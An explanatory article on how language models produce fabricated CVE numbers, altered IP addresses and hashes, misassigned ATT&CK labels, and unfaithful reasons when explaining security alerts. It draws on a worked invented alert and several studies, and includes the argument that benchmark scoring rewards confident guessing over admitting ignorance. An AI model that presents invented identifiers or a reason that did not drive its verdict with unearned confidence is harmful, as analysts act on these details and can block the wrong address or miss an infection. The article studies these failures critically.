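# Fabricated indicators, technique labels and reasons in language models' explanations of security alerts

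## What an alert explanation contains and how it can be wrong

A security alert is a notice from a detection system that some activity or file may be malicious. Analysts decide which alerts matter, but a large network produces more alerts than its analysts can study closely. Software vendors now use language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to write explanations of alerts that cover what happened, which known attack methods it resembles, and why the system flagged it as malicious.

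These explanations can be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. They may contain an internet address that no machine contacted, a vulnerability number that nobody issued, the wrong label from a standard catalog of attack methods, or an account of something the program never did. Even when all these details are accurate, an explanation may give a reason that played no part in the decision.

### From detector to analyst

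Alert explanations draw on telemetry, which is recorded machine activity. It includes network flow records, system logs, and reports from sandboxes, the isolated machines on which defenders run suspicious files to see what they do. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical attack. An employee opens a PDF attachment, a script inside it downloads malware, and the malware contacts its operator's server and scans the internal network. Three sensors each detect part of the attack. A sandbox identifies the PDF, an intrusion detection system flags the traffic to the server, and monitoring software on the company's machines logs the scanning.

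Products differ in what they give the language model after that. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes one product's process in detail. By default, the agent waits five minutes after an alert so that late events can arrive. If a first look suggests the activity is harmless, the agent stops. Otherwise, it looks up the file hashes, IP addresses and domains in Google's threat intelligence, retrieves when each first and last appeared, searches for related network traffic, and reconstructs which program started which. The analyst receives a disposition (true or false positive), a confidence level, and a summary of how the agent reached its conclusion. An investigation takes about a minute on average once it begins.

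Other products summarize many alerts together. Microsoft's incident summary in the Defender portal covers up to 100 alerts and gives, when the data are available, the time and place the attack began, a timeline, the machines involved, indicators of compromise and the names of threat actors. Elastic's *Attack Discovery* describes a similar tool that groups related alerts into a narrative and maps them to attack methods.

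The first person to read an alert's explanation is usually a junior analyst. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes a staffing scheme in which tier 1 analysts sort incoming alerts and pass the serious ones to tier 2 for investigation. Tier 1 analysts are the least likely to notice a wrong technique number, and they also have a queue to clear. Errors can also reach other organizations, because analysts share indicators and attack descriptions with them. Vasan and colleagues point out that a wrongly extracted indicator causes false alarms for everyone who receives it.

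It matters whether a model is explaining its own decision or another system's. The decision attached to an alert or a file, such as malicious or benign, is its verdict. Elastic's tool explains alerts that other detectors raised. Code Insight, a feature of the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, explains its own verdicts. VirusTotal (2025) describes a macOS program that no antivirus engine flagged. Code Insight identified it as malware that installs further components, and listed the address the program contacted and the files it wrote. Google's agent does some of both, since another detector raises the alert and the agent then judges whether the alert is right.

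When a written rule raised the alert, anyone can read the rule to see why it fired. A model reaches its own verdict through a computation that nobody can read in this way, and its explanation of the verdict is more output from the same model.

### The parts of an explanation and who issues the identifiers

Most explanations contain some mix of indicators, vulnerability numbers, labels for attack methods, a description of behavior, and a reason for the verdict.

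An indicator of compromise, or indicator, is a concrete trace of an attack, such as a file hash, IP address, domain or file path. No central body issues indicators. A fixed mathematical function computes a hash from a file's contents, so anyone who has the file can recompute it. Registries allocate IP addresses and domain names, but an address becomes an indicator only if it appears in an attack, and showing that requires evidence from the attack.

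A CVE number identifies one publicly disclosed software vulnerability. It consists of the letters CVE, a year, and at least four more digits, which the CVE Program's *CVE ID Syntax Change (Archived)* describes as arbitrary. Organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities issue the numbers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the authority with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier of the flawed product, gets the first chance to assign one. The published record must identify at least one product as affected or possibly affected, state the type of vulnerability, describe it in prose and link to a public reference. Authorities can also reject a number after publishing it, for instance when two numbers describe the same flaw. A reader therefore can't tell from the format of a CVE number in an explanation whether it is valid, was rejected or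 was never issued.

Labels for attack methods come from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of attacker behavior that the MITRE Corporation started in 2013 and updates twice a year. It draws mainly on public incident reports. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the "why" of an action and a technique as the "how". An attacker who wants passwords, for example, has the tactic of credential access. Dumping stored credentials from a machine is a technique for it, and dumping them from one particular Windows store is a sub-technique. A technique's identifier is the letter T and four digits, such as T1053 for Scheduled Task/Job. A sub-technique's identifier adds a point and three more digits. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019) describes the sub-technique T1053.005, which covers abuse of the Windows Task Scheduler.

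According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version of ATT&CK for enterprise networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Of the roughly ten million technique and sub-technique identifiers the format allows, only 706 are therefore valid. Some labels later lapse because MITRE revokes them in favor of others or deprecates them without replacement.

It is easy to check that a technique label exists but harder to check that it fits the alert. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *CyberThreat-Eval* that correct indicators are easy to identify because they are concrete and structured, while technique labels require expert judgment.

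No registry exists for checking the described behavior or the reason for a verdict. A reader has to compare the description with the telemetry or the program's code, and the stated reason with whatever made the decision.

### Four errors in one alert

Take an invented alert. Monitoring software on an office computer records four events within ten seconds:

- 09:14:02: Word opens invoice.docm, and a macro in the document starts PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool.
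- 09:14:05: PowerShell connects to 203.0.113.24.
- 09:14:09: PowerShell writes the file C:\Users\Public\upd.exe.
- 09:14:11: PowerShell adds a registry entry that will start upd.exe whenever the user logs on.

A detection rule fires on the fourth event. The rule raises an alert whenever a new registry entry of this kind points to a program in the public folder, and nothing in it concerns Word or the network. A language model receives the four records, without the text of the rule, and writes:

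> This is a true positive. A malicious document exploited CVE-1900-48213 to start PowerShell, which contacted 203.0.113.42 and saved upd.exe. PowerShell then established persistence (T1053.005), and upd.exe collected the user's saved browser passwords. The alert fired because Word started PowerShell.

The CVE number is fabricated in the sense that it has a valid format but refers to nothing. (The CVE Program reserves the prefix CVE-1900 for examples, so it is safe to use here.) The IP address is fabricated in a second sense, because it does not appear in the log it supposedly comes from. The log contains 203.0.113.24, but the explanation has the last two digits swapped. An analyst who blocks the address in the explanation leaves the attacker's server reachable.

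T1053.005 is a misassigned identifier, meaning a real identifier attached to the wrong thing. The tactic, persistence, is right because the registry entry keeps the attacker's foothold on the machine. But the attacker never used the Task Scheduler, so an analyst who looks there will find nothing.

The statement that passwords were stolen is an unsupported claim, meaning that the supplied evidence does not establish it. It might be true, since plenty of malware steals passwords, but no record shows upd.exe running. The word "exploited" is also unsupported, because a macro can start PowerShell without any software flaw.

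The last sentence of the explanation is harder to fault because it is true. Word did start PowerShell, and most analysts would find that suspicious. But that was not the reason for the verdict, since the rule fired on the registry entry. If the document turned out to be harmless and the analyst made an exception for Word to stop the false alarms, the alert would still fire again the next day.

An explanation is correct if it agrees with the facts of the case, and faithful if it agrees with what produced the verdict. Grounding, which means tying each statement to supplied evidence or an authoritative record, would expose the first three errors but not the fourth, because the log fully supports the statement in that one. Detecting the fourth error requires the rule itself or, where a model made the decision, experiments that test whether altering the evidence changes the verdict.

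### Precision, recall and F1

To count errors, researchers often split an explanation into atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone can check separately. The second sentence of the invented explanation contains at least four: that the document exploited a flaw, that the flaw has a particular number, that PowerShell contacted a certain address, and that it saved a file. A person can then grade each claim, or a second language model, called a model judge, can grade it against a reference answer or a list of criteria. Model judges can also make mistakes.

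Where the task is to produce a list, such as all the indicators in a log, two numbers describe the result. Precision is the share of reported items that are right. Recall is the share of right items that the model reported. Suppose a log contains six malicious indicators, and an explanation lists four, of which three are right. Precision is 3/4, or 0.75, and recall is 3/6, or 0.5. The usual way to combine them is their harmonic mean, F1:

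F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 here is 0.6. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model cannot get a high F1 by listing every possible item, or by listing only one that is likely to be correct. These scores don't distinguish between kinds of error. A fabricated address and a real but harmless one each count as one wrong item, although they arise differently and call for different checks.

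### Why false identifiers look right

A language model generates text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a few characters) at a time, picking each according to probabilities learned from a huge body of training text. That text contains many thousands of CVE numbers in the same format, so the model learns the format. But nothing about a flaw in a printer driver makes its number end in 48213 rather than 31877. The model can learn which number belongs to a flaw only if the two appear together in the training text, preferably often, and for most flaws they do so rarely or never.

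Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this intuition into a mathematical bound. They start from an easier task than writing, which is sorting plausible statements into valid and false ones when half of the test items are of each kind. Any language model can do this sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then prove that

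error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ

where V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated at the threshold. Both corrections are usually small after the first stage of training, known as pretraining. A model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will therefore also produce false ones.

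Misspellings are easy to recognize because they break a pattern, but no pattern distinguishes a person's birthday from the other 364 dates. For arbitrary facts like this, the share that a model gets wrong after pretraining should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This reasoning comes from Alan Turing's statistical estimate that the more things a sample contains only once, the more it must have missed altogether. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already reached a similar result, which holds even if the training text contains no mistakes.

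Neither paper deals with security identifiers, but CVE numbers fit the birthday case well. There are far more than 364 possible wrong answers, and the number of obscure CVEs is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* counts 17,223 new CVE records in November 2026, against 3,009 a year earlier. Many are too recent to be in any current model's training data. Models should make far fewer errors on famous numbers such as CVE-2021-44228, the flaw known as Log4Shell. That number appears on a great many web pages, and the 2023 paper found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that recur. But readers see famous and invented numbers presented with equal confidence.

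The growth in records makes made-up record numbers harder to catch. Epoch AI's monthly counts add up to about 106,000 records for January through November 2026. With that many numbers in use, a made-up one has a fair chance of belonging to an unrelated product, and it will then pass a check that only confirms the number exists.

There are only 706 ATT&CK labels and many recur often in public text, so models probably fabricate fewer of them and misassign more. Some of that text is wrong. Splunk's *Analytics Story*, a page from a security vendor, describes T1053.005 as a Linux scheduling command and gives Scheduled Task the number T1053.001, contrary to MITRE. Models can reproduce such errors from their training data.

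Kalai and colleagues think next-token prediction itself does little to explain why models fabricate identifiers. Their bound holds for any model fitted to the distribution of text, whatever order it produces the words in. Only digits can follow once a model has produced "CVE-2026-", but the model could have output "I don't know" before producing that prefix.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the rarity of models admitting ignorance to later training and to the way developers grade models. Most popular benchmarks award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right beats abstaining. The paper proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If the model should answer only when more than 90% confident, a wrong answer would lose nine points. A report template with an empty field for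 a CVE number probably rewards guessing in much the same way as the benchmarks.

None of this explains the swapped digits in the IP address, which the model only had to copy from its prompt. That error may come from how models receive text, which is as tokens rather than single characters. Kalai and colleagues give this as one reason a model failed to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". A reasoning model that first spelled out the word letter by letter counted correctly. Hashes and IP addresses also reach the model in multi-character pieces, so the same weakness could plausibly cause copying errors, though counting letters and copying digits are different tasks.

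## Misread network flows and logs

A model can copy all the values from a log correctly and still misinterpret them. This mistake is easy to make with network telemetry because much of it is bare numbers that can't be interpreted without knowing how the recording tool computed them.

Busy networks carry too many packets to store, so routers and monitoring tools commonly summarize each conversation between two machines in a single line, called a flow record. The line gives the two IP addresses, the port numbers (which identify the program at each end), counts of bytes and packets, and the duration. *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets* (Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann, 2021) proposed a set of 43 such fields and computed them for four public collections of attack traffic. It labeled a flow malicious if its addresses, ports and protocol matched the published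 list of attacks in that collection, so a flow can count as malicious even if every number in it is ordinary.

### Fifty flows, two raters

Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues (2025), in *eX-NIDS*, tested how well language models explain such records. They took 50 malicious flows from one of the four collections, which came from a test network that researchers attacked in 2018. For each flow, they told the model that an intrusion detection system had flagged it and asked the model to explain why, citing specific values. The models were explaining another system's decision without access to that system. The prompt also pushed them to find something suspicious even if the record contained nothing suspicious.

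The basic prompt contained only these instructions and the record. The eX-NIDS prompt added a definition of each field and the names of the protocols. It also gave the locations of the two IP addresses, threat intelligence reports about them, and their earlier connections. These additions made the average prompt five times as long.

Two experts judged the explanations on three criteria. An explanation was correct only if it interpreted the data properly in every argument. It was feature-consistent if it cited the fields accurately and did not, for example, change bits per second to bytes per second. It was factually consistent if it contained no invented or miscalculated details. The table gives the percentage of explanations that met each criterion.

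| Model | Prompt | Correct | Feature-consistent | Factually consistent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Basic | 26 (±6) | 84 (±5) | 42 (±7) | 50.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | eX-NIDS | 36 (±6) | 100 (±0) | 90 (±4) | 75.3 |
| GPT-4 | Basic | 40 (±6) | 96 (±2) | 78 (±5) | 71.3 |
| GPT-4 | eX-NIDS | 80 (±5) | 100 (±0) | 92 (±3) | 90.7 |

The ± figures match the standard errors for a sample of 50. Llama 3's gain in correctness, from 13 explanations to 18, could easily be due to chance, but GPT-4's gain, from 20 to 40, is much too large for that. Houssel and colleagues think Llama 3 gained less partly because it ignored the earlier connections, which GPT-4 used.

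Correctness is a strict measure because one bad argument fails the whole explanation. An explanation with eight independent arguments, each 89% likely to be right, would pass only about 40% of the time.

Houssel and colleagues sort the errors they saw with the basic prompt into three types:

- **Hallucinations** refer to values that are missing from the prompt or differ from it. These are fabricated in the sense of the swapped IP address in the invented alert.
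- **Inconsistent references** come from not knowing what a field means. Llama 3, for example, treated the presence of packets between 256 and 512 bytes long as an attempt to evade inspection.
- **Misinterpretations** take a real value and draw the wrong conclusion. Llama 3 called source port 54611 unusual for legitimate traffic, but computers routinely pick a high port like this for the client's end of a connection.

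The types overlap, because one of the two examples of a hallucination, a complaint about source port 50879, looks like the same mistake as the one about port 54611.

### A connection of 47 milliseconds

The paper includes one flow record and GPT-4's explanations of it from both prompts. A machine at 18.219.193.20 connected to a web server, sent it 1,247 bytes in 11 packets, and got back 2,406 bytes in 10 packets. GPT-4 misinterpreted two of the record's fields in both explanations.

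One is TCP_FLAGS, which has the value 27. TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, marks packets with one-bit flags. SYN opens a connection, ACK acknowledges received data, PSH asks for data to go straight to the application, and FIN closes the connection. Each flag has its own power of two, so the value has only one decomposition:

27 = 1 (FIN) + 2 (SYN) + 8 (PSH) + 16 (ACK)

Sarhan and colleagues define the TCP flags field as "Cumulative of all TCP flags", so it combines the flags from every packet in the flow. Any connection that opens, transfers some data and closes normally can therefore have a value of 27. SYN and FIN would be suspicious together in a single packet, because that packet would open and close a connection at once. The German research institute FKIE has published sample rows from these datasets, including a benign flow with 27 in all three of its flag fields.

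With the basic prompt, GPT-4 overlooked PSH and wrote that SYN and FIN don't usually occur in the same packet, so the value might indicate a way around a firewall or a flood of connection requests. The eX-NIDS prompt defined the fields, but GPT-4 again overlooked PSH and called the combination unusual. This time it explained that the flags normally belong to separate stages of a connection. That is true, but the record covers the whole connection, so it includes the flags from every stage.

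The other field is the duration, 4,294,920 milliseconds. GPT-4 accepted this figure as accurate. Its first explanation suggested data theft or contact with an attacker's control server. The second gave the duration as "over 71 minutes" and suggested a persistent connection for maintaining unauthorized access.

The connection probably lasted 47 milliseconds. Many programs store times in 32-bit counters, which can hold 2^32 different values. If a calculation goes below zero, the counter wraps around to the top of its range, like an old car's odometer running backward from 00000 to 99999. In microseconds:

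2^32 − 47,000 = 4,294,967,296 − 47,000 = 4,294,920,296

That is 4,294,920 in whole milliseconds. A program that mistakenly subtracted the end time from the start time would produce exactly this number for a 47-millisecond connection.

The wraparound is an inference, because the dataset defines the field only as "Flow duration in milliseconds". But the evidence for it is strong, and some of it was in GPT-4's prompt. The record's two other duration fields, one for each direction, both contain 47. Its throughput fields also fit a duration of 47 milliseconds. Sending 1,247 bytes in that time is about 212,000 bits per second, and the record lists 200,000. Over 71 minutes, the average would have been about 2 bits per second.

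FKIE's sample rows show the same pattern in other flows. Five of the ten rows in the 43-field format have a nonzero total duration. In four of them, the total duration and the client-to-server duration add up to 4,294,967, the number of whole milliseconds in 2^32 microseconds. In the fifth, they add up to 4,294,966.

A real 71-minute record would also be surprising. The researchers made the dataset with a tool called nProbe, which by default exports flows in intervals of at most two minutes, according to Luay, Layeghy and colleagues (2025) in *Temporal Analysis of NetFlow Datasets for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*.

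The long duration is of no use here, even as a statistical clue. FKIE also shows ten benign flows from an earlier version of the same traffic collection, and nine of them lasted more than 69 minutes.

The second explanation contradicts itself. It describes the throughput as a lot of data moving in a short period, but the connection as extremely long. It also suggests that the 2,406 bytes might be stolen data, though that is roughly one page of plain text. An analyst who believed this explanation would look for an intruder who held a connection open for over an hour.

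The added context included a more relevant reason, a report linking the source address to password-guessing attacks. But the traffic dates from 2018 and the lookup came years later, so the report could be about someone else who used the address in the meantime.

This example also casts doubt on the scores. Houssel and colleagues illustrate factual inconsistency with a model that converts 4,294,964 milliseconds to 43 minutes instead of "the actual 71 minutes". By the same arithmetic, that connection lasted about 3 milliseconds, so 71 minutes is wrong but counts as correct under the raters' standard. They also praise the second explanation for its grasp of the field definitions, and criticize the first for dwelling on trivia such as TCP flags, which both explanations discuss. They don't report the raters' marks for this flow, so nobody can calculate a corrected score, but 80% is probably too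 high.

### Newer tests on packet captures

The GPT-4 version in this study dates from November 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. *Do LLMs Understand Network Traces?* (Gosálvez-White, Magán-Carrión and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test, but it also used models from 2024, two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The researchers converted packet captures into text and asked the models 19 questions that a program could answer exactly, such as which ports were used most or which connections failed. All the traffic was benign and the models had no alert to explain, so the test measures only how well they read network traffic.

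Another model, Llama 3.3, labelled each answer correct, partly correct or incorrect. In a separate check on 608 answers, its labels matched a human rater's 95.1% of the time and were usually stricter when the two differed.

The best model, Qwen 2.5 72B, got 60% of the questions fully right when the capture filled half the available prompt space, but only 39% when it filled all of it. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 20% to 9.5%. The two families aren't directly comparable, because Llama's larger prompts held about five times as many packets. Keeping only the fields for the protocol in question generally helped, but Qwen 2.5 72B still got only 46% right with a full prompt.

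Several of the errors would be serious in an alert explanation. When the capture had no traffic of the requested kind, three of the four models often replied with invented values or the empty table's column names instead of the correct answer, "None". Models sometimes confused the client with the server. They also reported completed connections in traffic from a port scan, in which someone probes a machine for open ports, when the target had refused or ignored the attempts. An analyst reading that would think the scan had found a way in. Gosálvez-White and colleagues attribute some of the trouble tracking connections to their own filter, which removed the IP addresses.

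### Explanations of attacks in system logs

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on system audit logs, which record the files each program on a machine opened, the programs it started and the connections it made. The models are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller models from 2025. The paper's benchmark, AuditBench, has 51 scenarios. The researchers staged 25 on virtual machines and took the other 26 from a public dataset released by DARPA, the US defense research agency.

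In the triage task, the model decides whether the activity is an attack. In the other three, it looks for persistence, lateral movement (spreading from one machine to another) or exfiltration (sending data out). For each suspicious event, the model writes down the evidence for and against an attack, weighs it, and rates the suspicion as low, medium or high. The main results count only high ratings as detections.

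Anand and colleagues graded the explanations using textual entailment, which tests whether one text, the premise, supports the claims in another, the hypothesis. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the premise, a paragraph on what really happened, from the researchers' record of every attack step. The model's explanation was the hypothesis, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored how well the premise supported it, from 1 (no support) to 5 (full support).

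In one scenario, the attacker adds a login key to a machine to return later without a password. The premise supports an explanation that describes this, but an explanation that also has the attacker copying the password file should lose points, because that isn't in the premise. The judge had instructions to reward relevant behavior and details such as malicious file names, and to penalize contradictions and irrelevant details about harmless activity.

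The table gives the average scores. Its last column shows how many of the 40 attacks in the three non-triage tasks each model found when it read the logs in a compact format. These counts are sums of the paper's detection results.

| Model | Triage | Lateral movement | Persistence | Exfiltration | Attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.27 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.52 | 14 |
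| GPT-5 mini | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 3.67 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.34 | 4.80 | 4.12 | 3.96 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.36 | 4.40 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 26 |
| Average | 3.79 | 4.64 | 4.42 | 4.23 | |

These scores are fairly high, but they are a poor way to rank models because they cover only true positives, the attacks each model correctly identified. Llama 4 Maverick has perfect scores in three tasks, but it detected fewer than a third of the attacks in them, and those may have been the easy ones to explain. The Gemini models detected more than twice as many attacks as Llama, so they had to explain more of the difficult ones. GPT-5's perfect score for lateral movement covers only the 2 instances it detected out of 24 in the compact logs.

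The scores also can't be compared with the percentages from eX-NIDS. An explanation with one false detail could still get a 4 here, while Houssel and colleagues would have failed it.

To check the judge, two of the researchers rated 30 randomly chosen explanations. They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.409 between the two humans and 0.575 between the judge and the humans' consensus. In both comparisons, 93.3% of the ratings were within one point of each other. The judge was harsher than the humans by 0.2 points on average. Anand and colleagues call the method "reasonably reliable", which seems fair for averages over many explanations. But most scores are near the top of the five-point scale, so agreement within one point is not very impressive. The low agreement between the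 humans suggests that the quality of an explanation is hard to determine. There is no sign that the Gemini judge favored its own model family, since the two Gemini models have the lowest triage scores.

The bigger gap is that nobody scored the explanations of false alarms. In the triage task, the models read the compact logs of harmless activity, split into 166 segments. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 134 of the segments as attacks, GPT-5 flagged 15 and GPT-5 mini flagged 12. Each false alarm came with an argument that the activity was malicious, which an analyst would have to recognize as wrong.

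Anand and colleagues read the models' reasoning for the 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models shared. In 18 of these, the reasoning relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. One harmless scheduled task was named "clear_logs" and ran a file called DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat. Gemini 2.5 Pro called the task's name the most damning evidence, and GPT-5 inferred from the file's name that it deleted security logs. The names were in the logs, so these claims are unsupported rather than fabricated. A program's name is only weak evidence of what it does, because its author can call it anything.

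In 17 of the 19 cases, the models also cited the order of events, such as one program starting another. Both attacks and administrators' scripts produce such sequences.

Some of these alarms may have been reasonable. Anand and colleagues consider four of the 19 hard to judge without information from outside the logs. These include activity that switched off system integrity checks and changed Outlook's anti-spam settings. DARPA labeled this activity benign, but a security team that saw it on its network might well want to investigate.

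## Invented, altered and misclassified indicators of compromise

Analysts act on indicators more directly than on any other part of an explanation. They paste an address into a firewall's blocklist or search every machine in the company for a file hash, often without rereading the sentence it came from. A language model can get an indicator wrong in five ways:

- It alters or drops a long string while copying it.
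- It copies a string correctly but misstates what the string is or belongs to.
- It carries over a value from other material in the prompt, such as an example.
- It calls a harmless file or address malicious.
- It leaves out a real indicator.

### Strings altered in copying

In *Trust But Verify*, a paper for the SANS Technology Institute, Peterson (2025) tested little besides copying. He gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o a set of 200 indicators to convert to STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat data between organizations. The set contained URLs, IP addresses and MD5 hashes, which are 32 characters long. The models only had to put each value into the correct STIX structure, without deciding whether it was malicious.

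Both models produced valid STIX every time, but they did not preserve the values. Although Gemini did better overall, both models often left out the hashes or translated them wrongly. Peterson considers the inconsistency of these errors a major obstacle to using the models in security data pipelines.

A format check can't show whether an MD5 hash is correct, because any 32 characters from 0–9 and a–f are well-formed. Hashes are probably harder for a model to copy than URLs, because the characters it has already copied don't help it predict the next one. Most URLs contain words, so a model that has copied half a word can predict the rest.

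An indicator's length also affects how reliably a model copies it. Suppose a model miscopies one character in a thousand, independently of the others. It would then copy an 11-character IP address correctly 98.9% of the time, a 32-character MD5 hash 96.8%, and a 64-character SHA-256 hash 93.8%. Real errors won't be independent, since models handle several characters at once, but longer strings still give a model more chances to make a mistake.

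The consequences of altering an indicator also depend on its type. There are 2^128 possible MD5 hashes, so an altered one almost certainly matches no file. An analyst who searches for it finds nothing, and an infected machine looks clean. IPv4 has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and most belong to someone, so an analyst who blocks an altered address may block someone unrelated to the attack.

Newer models seem to copy indicators much better. Vasan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 to write up an analyst's findings on four intrusions as STIX files. Standard software could read every file, and each contained all the indicators in the findings. Four intrusions are a small sample, but Peterson's models failed at a similar task a year earlier.

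### Real strings in the wrong role

The newer models made their mistakes when linking the indicators. Each STIX file had to link file hashes to the programs they identify, and programs to the techniques the attacker used them for. The findings supported 38 links. Claude Opus 4.8 found 34 of them and added 14 wrong ones. GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 found all 38 but added 29 and 35 wrong ones, respectively. Some files linked one program's hash to other programs as well, so an analyst who found that hash on a machine could not tell from the file which program was there.

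*CyberThreat-Eval*, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, includes a case in which a model extracted a commit ID beginning with 96ad4e and reported it as a SHA-1 hash, as if it identified a malicious file. A commit ID identifies a saved version of a software project, usually in the version-control program Git.

The model's label is partly right, because Git computes commit IDs with SHA-1 by default. A commit ID and a file's SHA-1 hash are both 40 hexadecimal characters long, so only the surrounding text distinguishes them. But a commit ID identifies a project's state and history, and no file on an infected machine will have that ID as its hash.

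Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, built the benchmark from the daily work of a corporate threat intelligence team. It follows the three stages of that work:

- **Triage:** the model accepts or rejects 488 published articles about security incidents and gives the accepted ones a priority.
- **Deep search:** starting from 55 articles, the model looks for other web pages that add something new.
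- **Drafting:** the model extracts indicators and technique labels from articles, and writes about who was behind the attack and how it happened.

For the drafting stage, experts labeled 1,310 indicators. The table gives each model's precision.

| Model | Indicator precision |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 |
| o3-mini | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.69 |

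Between 12% and 31% of the reported indicators were therefore wrong. The models did far worse on technique labels. o3-mini, a reasoning model, took 13 times as long as GPT-4o to gain less than three percentage points. Chen and colleagues don't break the errors down, so it isn't clear how many involved a wrong role, as with the commit ID. They also don't report recall for indicators, and a model can get high precision by listing only the obvious ones.

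One way to avoid copying errors is to have an ordinary program find the strings and use the model only to interpret them. LANCE, the system described in *Uncovering Reliable Indicators* (Froudakis, Avgetidis and colleagues, 2025), finds candidate strings in a threat report by their format, and a language model then labels each one from its context. The security vendor SentinelOne describes a similar method in *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph*. Pattern matching is accurate enough for hashes and IP addresses, so the models mainly supply context, such as an indicator's function in the attack and the stage when the attacker used it.

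This design prevents alterations as long as the strings in the final text come from the program, not the model. The model can still assign a string the wrong role. For example, a pattern for SHA-1 hashes also matches every full-length commit ID, so the model still has to distinguish the two.

### Values carried over from the prompt

A model may also put a real value from one part of its prompt where a value from another part belongs. Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Syntax*, measured something close to this while studying how well language models write detection rules for Snort. Snort is an open-source program that compares network traffic with a list of rules and raises an alert when one matches. A Snort rule specifies addresses and ports, the content to look for, and a message for the analyst.

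The models received a description of a network, including its machines, their services and their known vulnerabilities. In some runs, the prompt also contained proof-of-concept exploits, which are sample programs that show how to attack a vulnerability. The researchers tested 27 open models, none from a family newer than DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025.

Di Filippo and colleagues counted a rule as hallucinated if it met either of two conditions:

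- It contained an IP address that matched none in the context, not counting standard placeholders such as the one for "my home network".
- Its description referred to a vulnerability or exploit that was neither in the context nor logically linked to a vulnerability there.

The share of hallucinated rules rose from 2.81% to 12.91% when the prompt included exploits. Wrong addresses were more common than wrong vulnerabilities. Including exploits also increased the average share of rules with valid syntax, which Snort accepted, from 67% to 75%.

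The researchers suggest three reasons for the increase. Exploit code often contains sample addresses and ports, which the model may reuse without adapting them to the network. The exploits also lengthened the prompts from about 7,500 tokens to more than 58,000 on average, which could confuse a model tracking several vulnerabilities. Finally, the exploits encouraged the models to write more specific rules, which leave more room for error.

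The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Testing a prompt with equally long exploits but no sample addresses would show how much of the increase comes from reuse. The researchers also suspect that the models memorized some of the addresses from public Snort rules during training, rather than copying them from the prompt.

The first condition in their definition depends on what "context" means. A sample address in an exploit is in the prompt, so it counts as hallucinated only if "context" means the description of the network. The researchers presumably intend this meaning, since they list reused sample addresses as a cause. A program that checks for hallucinated addresses would miss these errors if it accepted any address in the prompt, but would catch them if it searched only the telemetry.

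Alert explanations face a similar risk when a product adds threat intelligence to the prompt, because that material contains many addresses from other attacks. In the eX-NIDS test, however, extra context made explanations far more factually consistent, perhaps because it was about the flow itself and contained less that the model could confuse with the evidence.

The 12.91% covers only errors that a program can detect. Ten specialists also reviewed rules by DeepSeek-R1 70B, after the researchers removed the hallucinated ones, and judged only 37.5% of them fit to deploy. One rule watched port 22 for a service that ran on port 2222. Another detected SMB, a file-sharing protocol, but its message described a password-guessing attack on SSH, a protocol for remote logins. If someone deployed that rule, every alert it raised would include a wrong explanation, even if the language model was no longer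 in use.

### Harmless artifacts reported and real ones missed

Indicators are easy to extract from published articles, whose writers have already picked out what matters. An alert explanation usually starts from raw telemetry, which mixes the attacker's traces with the machine's other activity. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners who produce threat intelligence. Thirteen said that noisy logs kept them from extracting the relevant events, and 16 questioned whether AI could filter raw logs reliably.

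To test this, the researchers ran 49 malware samples in a security vendor's sandbox, which produced one report per sample. The indicator results come only from these reports. For the study's other experiments, such as the STIX conversion, the researchers replayed five real attack campaigns on a small network with its own domain controller, workstations and attacker's server. Each replay followed a published incident report and took 10 to 22 steps.

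The first draft of the labels came from the vendor's automatic annotations. Two analysts then worked out the final labels independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers tuned their prompts on four reports and kept 45 for the test, which contain 1,472 labeled indicators: files, registry keys (entries in the Windows settings database), mutexes (markers that programs use to coordinate, for example to avoid running twice) and network artifacts.

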